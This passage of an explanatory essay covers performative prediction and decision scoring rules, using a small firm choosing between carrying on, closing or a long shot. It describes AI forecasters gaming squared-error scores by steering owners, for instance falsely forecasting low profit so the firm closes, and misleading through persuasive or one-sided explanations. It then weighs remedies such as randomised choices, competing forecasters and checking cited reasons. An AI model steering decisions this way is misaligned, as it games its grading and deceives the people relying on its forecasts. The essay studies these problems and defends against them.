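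The firm can follow only one course, so nobody finds out whether the other forecasts were right. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) shows how an expert can exploit this. In its example, a company is choosing between solar and wind power. Current forecasts give solar a two-thirds chance of making a profit and wind a two-fifths chance. An expert agrees about wind but believes that solar's chance is only one-third. The company pays for improvements to its forecasts, but only for the option it chooses.

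If the expert is honest about both, the company picks wind, where the expert had nothing to add, so the expert earns nothing. If the expert is honest about solar but claims that wind has no chance, the company picks solar. The expert then earns an average of 2/9 of a point for correcting the solar forecast, and nobody tests the lie about wind.

An AI graded on squared error could close Armstrong's firm in the same way. Suppose again that profit from carrying on varies by about £20,000 and that the owner could close the firm and take a job paying £40,000. Honest forecasts lead the owner to carry on, and the AI typically misses by £20,000. If it instead forecasts only £30,000 for carrying on, the owner takes the job. The closed firm earns zero, as the AI forecast for closing, so the AI gets a perfect score. The false forecast of £30,000 doesn't come true, but nobody can check it because the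 firm has closed.

Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that this problem is general. If a firm always picks the option with the best forecast, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can guarantee that a single forecaster will lead it to the option it would truly prefer. The result concerns forecasters that can gain from influencing the choice. A frozen model trained on old records has no such incentive, but it can still produce misleading forecasts from them. Suppose owners usually bet everything on a long shot only when a large customer has already promised to buy, and that promise raises the chance of success from 20% to 60%. A model trained on those owners' records might forecast an average of £30 million for an owner with no such customer, when the true average is £10 million.

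On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander thinks this gap between "what happens when firms do this" and "what would happen if you did it" is fatal to prediction markets on conditional questions, because no rule for settling the bets can close it. He thinks people can ask an AI the question they mean, though nobody will be able to grade its forecast with certainty.

### Testing options at random

Chen and colleagues proved that a scoring method can reward honest forecasts for every option if the firm gives each option some chance of being chosen. Suppose the firm chooses the option with the best forecast 98% of the time and each of the other two 1% of the time. Developers then divide the score by the probability of the option chosen, so the score for an option with a 1% chance is multiplied by 100. On average each forecast has equal weight, and the AI can't improve its score by pushing the firm towards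 a particular option. Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question per exam. If any question might be marked, and the marks make up for unequal chances, students have a reason to prepare for them all.

The firm can read the forecasts before it sets the odds, and can give its preferred option a chance as close to 100% as it likes. But every option must have some chance of being chosen, and the firm must carry out whichever one is drawn. If closing a healthy company worth £1 million loses its whole value, a 1% yearly chance of closing it costs £10,000 a year on average, a tenth of the firm's profit. Hudson doubts that people could commit to choosing a sufficiently bad option, and notes that tiny probabilities require enormous amounts of training data. The method would suit a chain of 500 shops trying out window displays much better than an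 owner with one company.

Random tests are unnecessary when the firm's choice doesn't affect the fact that matters. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) describes a score that grades a recommendation against an outside outcome, whether or not anyone follows it. If an AI advises a manufacturer to buy next year's steel now, the later price of steel will show whether the advice was good, even if the manufacturer ignores it. The long shot has no such outside outcome, because its result is unknown until someone pays for it.

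### Paying for profit instead of accuracy

A firm that refuses to choose at random can change what it rewards. *Decision Scoring Rules*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, shows that a firm that always follows its expert's advice should pay the expert with shares in the result. The expert then earns more when the firm does, so both want the best option. To learn how good that option is, the firm can sell the shares at rising prices. If each share pays £1 for every £1 million of profit, an expert who expects £10 million on average will keep buying until the price reaches £10.

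They also proved that the firm can't reward accuracy about anything else that depends on the choice, such as the chance of a particular result, without tempting the expert to recommend options that are easy to predict. An AI trained without such rewards would have a reason to reveal that the long shot earns £10 million on average, but not that it fails four times in five.

The owner can allow for that risk only by stating in advance what each result is worth. If £50 million is worth twice as much to the owner as £100,000, and zero is worth nothing, the long shot scores 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 against 1 for carrying on, so the AI would recommend carrying on. Hudson objects that people find it hard to specify their values this completely. An AI rewarded for profit also has an explicit incentive to influence what the firm does, which the designers of pure forecasters hoped to avoid.

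Oesterheld and Conitzer add that when a firm consults several experts, none of them should be able to sell the firm's shares short. An expert who could short the shares would profit from giving bad advice, like the trader who pushes a manager into cancelling a good project.

Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest a simpler comparison for an AI that picks from a list of research projects. The funder pays for the AI's choice and for another project drawn at random, then rewards the AI according to how much better its choice turned out. This method could direct a firm's attention to a neglected project, and the only added cost is the second project.

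### Options nobody has named

All these methods need a list of options, and an owner can't list an option they haven't thought of. Adding "something else" to the list doesn't help much. If the AI forecasts £10 million for "something else", the owner has a large number and no idea what it refers to, as in Armstrong's story.

A language model could draw up a longer list, and the firm would not have to ask about each item. Hudson shows that a firm can find the best option by repeatedly splitting the list in half and asking which half would lead to the better result. A trillion business models would take about 40 comparisons. Hudson also gives a shortcut, in which an AI predicts which option the firm will choose and the firm then compares that option with all the rest together. Both methods rely on competition between forecasters to keep the answers honest.

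Detail matters as well as length. In Hudson's example, a professor asks how much they would enjoy lunch at each nearby restaurant, without saying what they would order. A forecast that they won't enjoy a particular restaurant may lead them to order something cheap there, which makes the forecast come true. "Carrying on" is equally vague for a firm. An owner who reads a poor forecast for it might carry on but stop hiring and advertising. Even if the question names the firm's action, other readers can still react to the forecast. For the company with a baseline of 6, if investors and customers see the forecast, the only self-confirming forecast for carrying on is still 10.5.

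### Two forecasters in competition

Hudson's remedy is to ask two AIs for conditional forecasts and grade each on its score minus the other's. If both are equally accurate, each gets a grade of zero whichever option the firm chooses. Steering the firm towards a more predictable option would raise both AIs' scores equally, so neither would gain.

Suppose the first AI tries to close Armstrong's firm by forecasting £30,000 for carrying on. The second can forecast the true average of £100,000. In Hudson's simplest version, the firm believes the more favourable forecast for each option, so it carries on. In thousands of pounds, the first AI's average squared error is 70² + 20² = 5,300 and the second's is 20² = 400, so the second gains 4,900 points and the first loses as many. Exaggerating also fails, because if one AI overstates the long shot so that the firm chooses it, the other can win by forecasting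 it honestly.

Hudson proved that whenever neither AI can improve its score by changing only its own forecasts, the firm chooses its best option and both AIs forecast that option honestly. Only zero-sum scoring rules of this kind can achieve this without favouring particular outcomes in advance. The AIs have less incentive to be accurate about options the firm rejects, although an AI that badly understates a good option gives its rival a chance to outscore it.

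In the small simulation where Hudson's networks learned to steer a user, competition prevented the steering and could also remove it from networks that had already learned it. Making one network produce two slightly different forecasts and compete against itself removed the steering faster and more completely than training that only stopped counting the effect on the user's choice.

The proof assumes that both AIs have the true odds, which no forecaster of a real business has. Even an AI that had them might go a long time without being rewarded for its accuracy. Suppose one AI correctly forecasts an average of £10 million for the long shot and its rival forecasts £50,000. The owner bets on the long shot. Four times in five it earns nothing, and the AI that was right loses the contest by about 100 points (in squared millions of pounds). One time in five it earns £50 million, and that AI wins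 by about 895. Its average score is much better than its rival's, but most owners who tried this once would conclude that they had trusted the wrong forecaster.

Competition between AIs also does little to remove the steering under the original question, which asks for the firm's total profit. If a single forecast of zero is enough to make the owner quit and two AIs have both forecast zero, neither can gain by changing its answer.

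### Asking for reasons

None of the earlier proposals relied on the reasons and sources that current AI forecasters already give with their numbers. An owner can use the reasons to tell which of the two meanings a forecast of zero has. For example, "Your largest customer has stopped paying its suppliers" describes a threat that exists whether or not the owner reads about it. An owner who instead read "You are likely to close the firm" would learn of no such threat and so would have no reason to close.

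Even an imperfect check of a named threat can be worth making. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that an AI forecasts zero for 10% of sound businesses, so that the chance of a real threat is 34%. The owner phones a few of the customer's suppliers, a check that would confirm a real threat 95% of the time and wrongly confirm a false one 5% of the time. The chance that the threat is real then rises to 91% after a confirmation and falls to 3% without one. An owner who should close only above 60% should therefore close after a confirmation and stay open otherwise.

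Giving reasons is also the AI's most direct way to reveal a hidden option. It can name the project, explain why it might earn £50 million and say it will probably fail. The owner can then test the idea cheaply before cancelling anything else.

Asking for reasons is risky because they make a forecast more persuasive as well as more informative. Forecasting zero for sound businesses improves an AI's score only if a large majority of owners close the firm in response. People who have spent years building a business would seldom close it because of a bare number, but they might do so more often after reading an alarming, well-sourced account of its coming failure. If developers graded such an AI on live results, training could favour whichever explanations owners acted on, because the score depends on the profit, not on whether the explanation was true.

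Checking the cited facts reduces this danger, especially facts that the firm's own decision can't change, such as a customer's unpaid bills. But an AI can still mislead with true facts by leaving out the reassuring ones. Grading only unread forecasts would remove the reward for persuasion, but the explanations would then go ungraded, and the owner would still have to judge them.

| Remedy | Can the AI still gain by steering the firm? | Can the firm learn of a hidden option? | Main drawback |
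|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual forecast | No, if firms behave normally without a forecast | No | Someone must sometimes go without a forecast, or the AI must imagine it |
| Short answers from a list | Yes, since zero can still close the firm | Only as an unexplained number | Removing extreme answers also removes real warnings |
| Conditional forecasts, with the firm choosing the best | Yes, by misjudging options that the firm then rejects | Only if someone lists it | Nobody grades the rejected forecasts |
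| Conditional forecasts with some random choices | No | Only if someone lists it | The firm must sometimes choose a bad option |
| Payment from the firm's profit | Yes, but towards whatever the firm has said it values | Only if someone lists it | No reward for honesty about the risk of failure |
| Two competing forecasters | No, if both know the true odds | Only if someone lists it | A good forecaster may lose most single contests |
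| Reasons with the number | Yes, and more persuasively | Yes | A false or one-sided explanation can convince |
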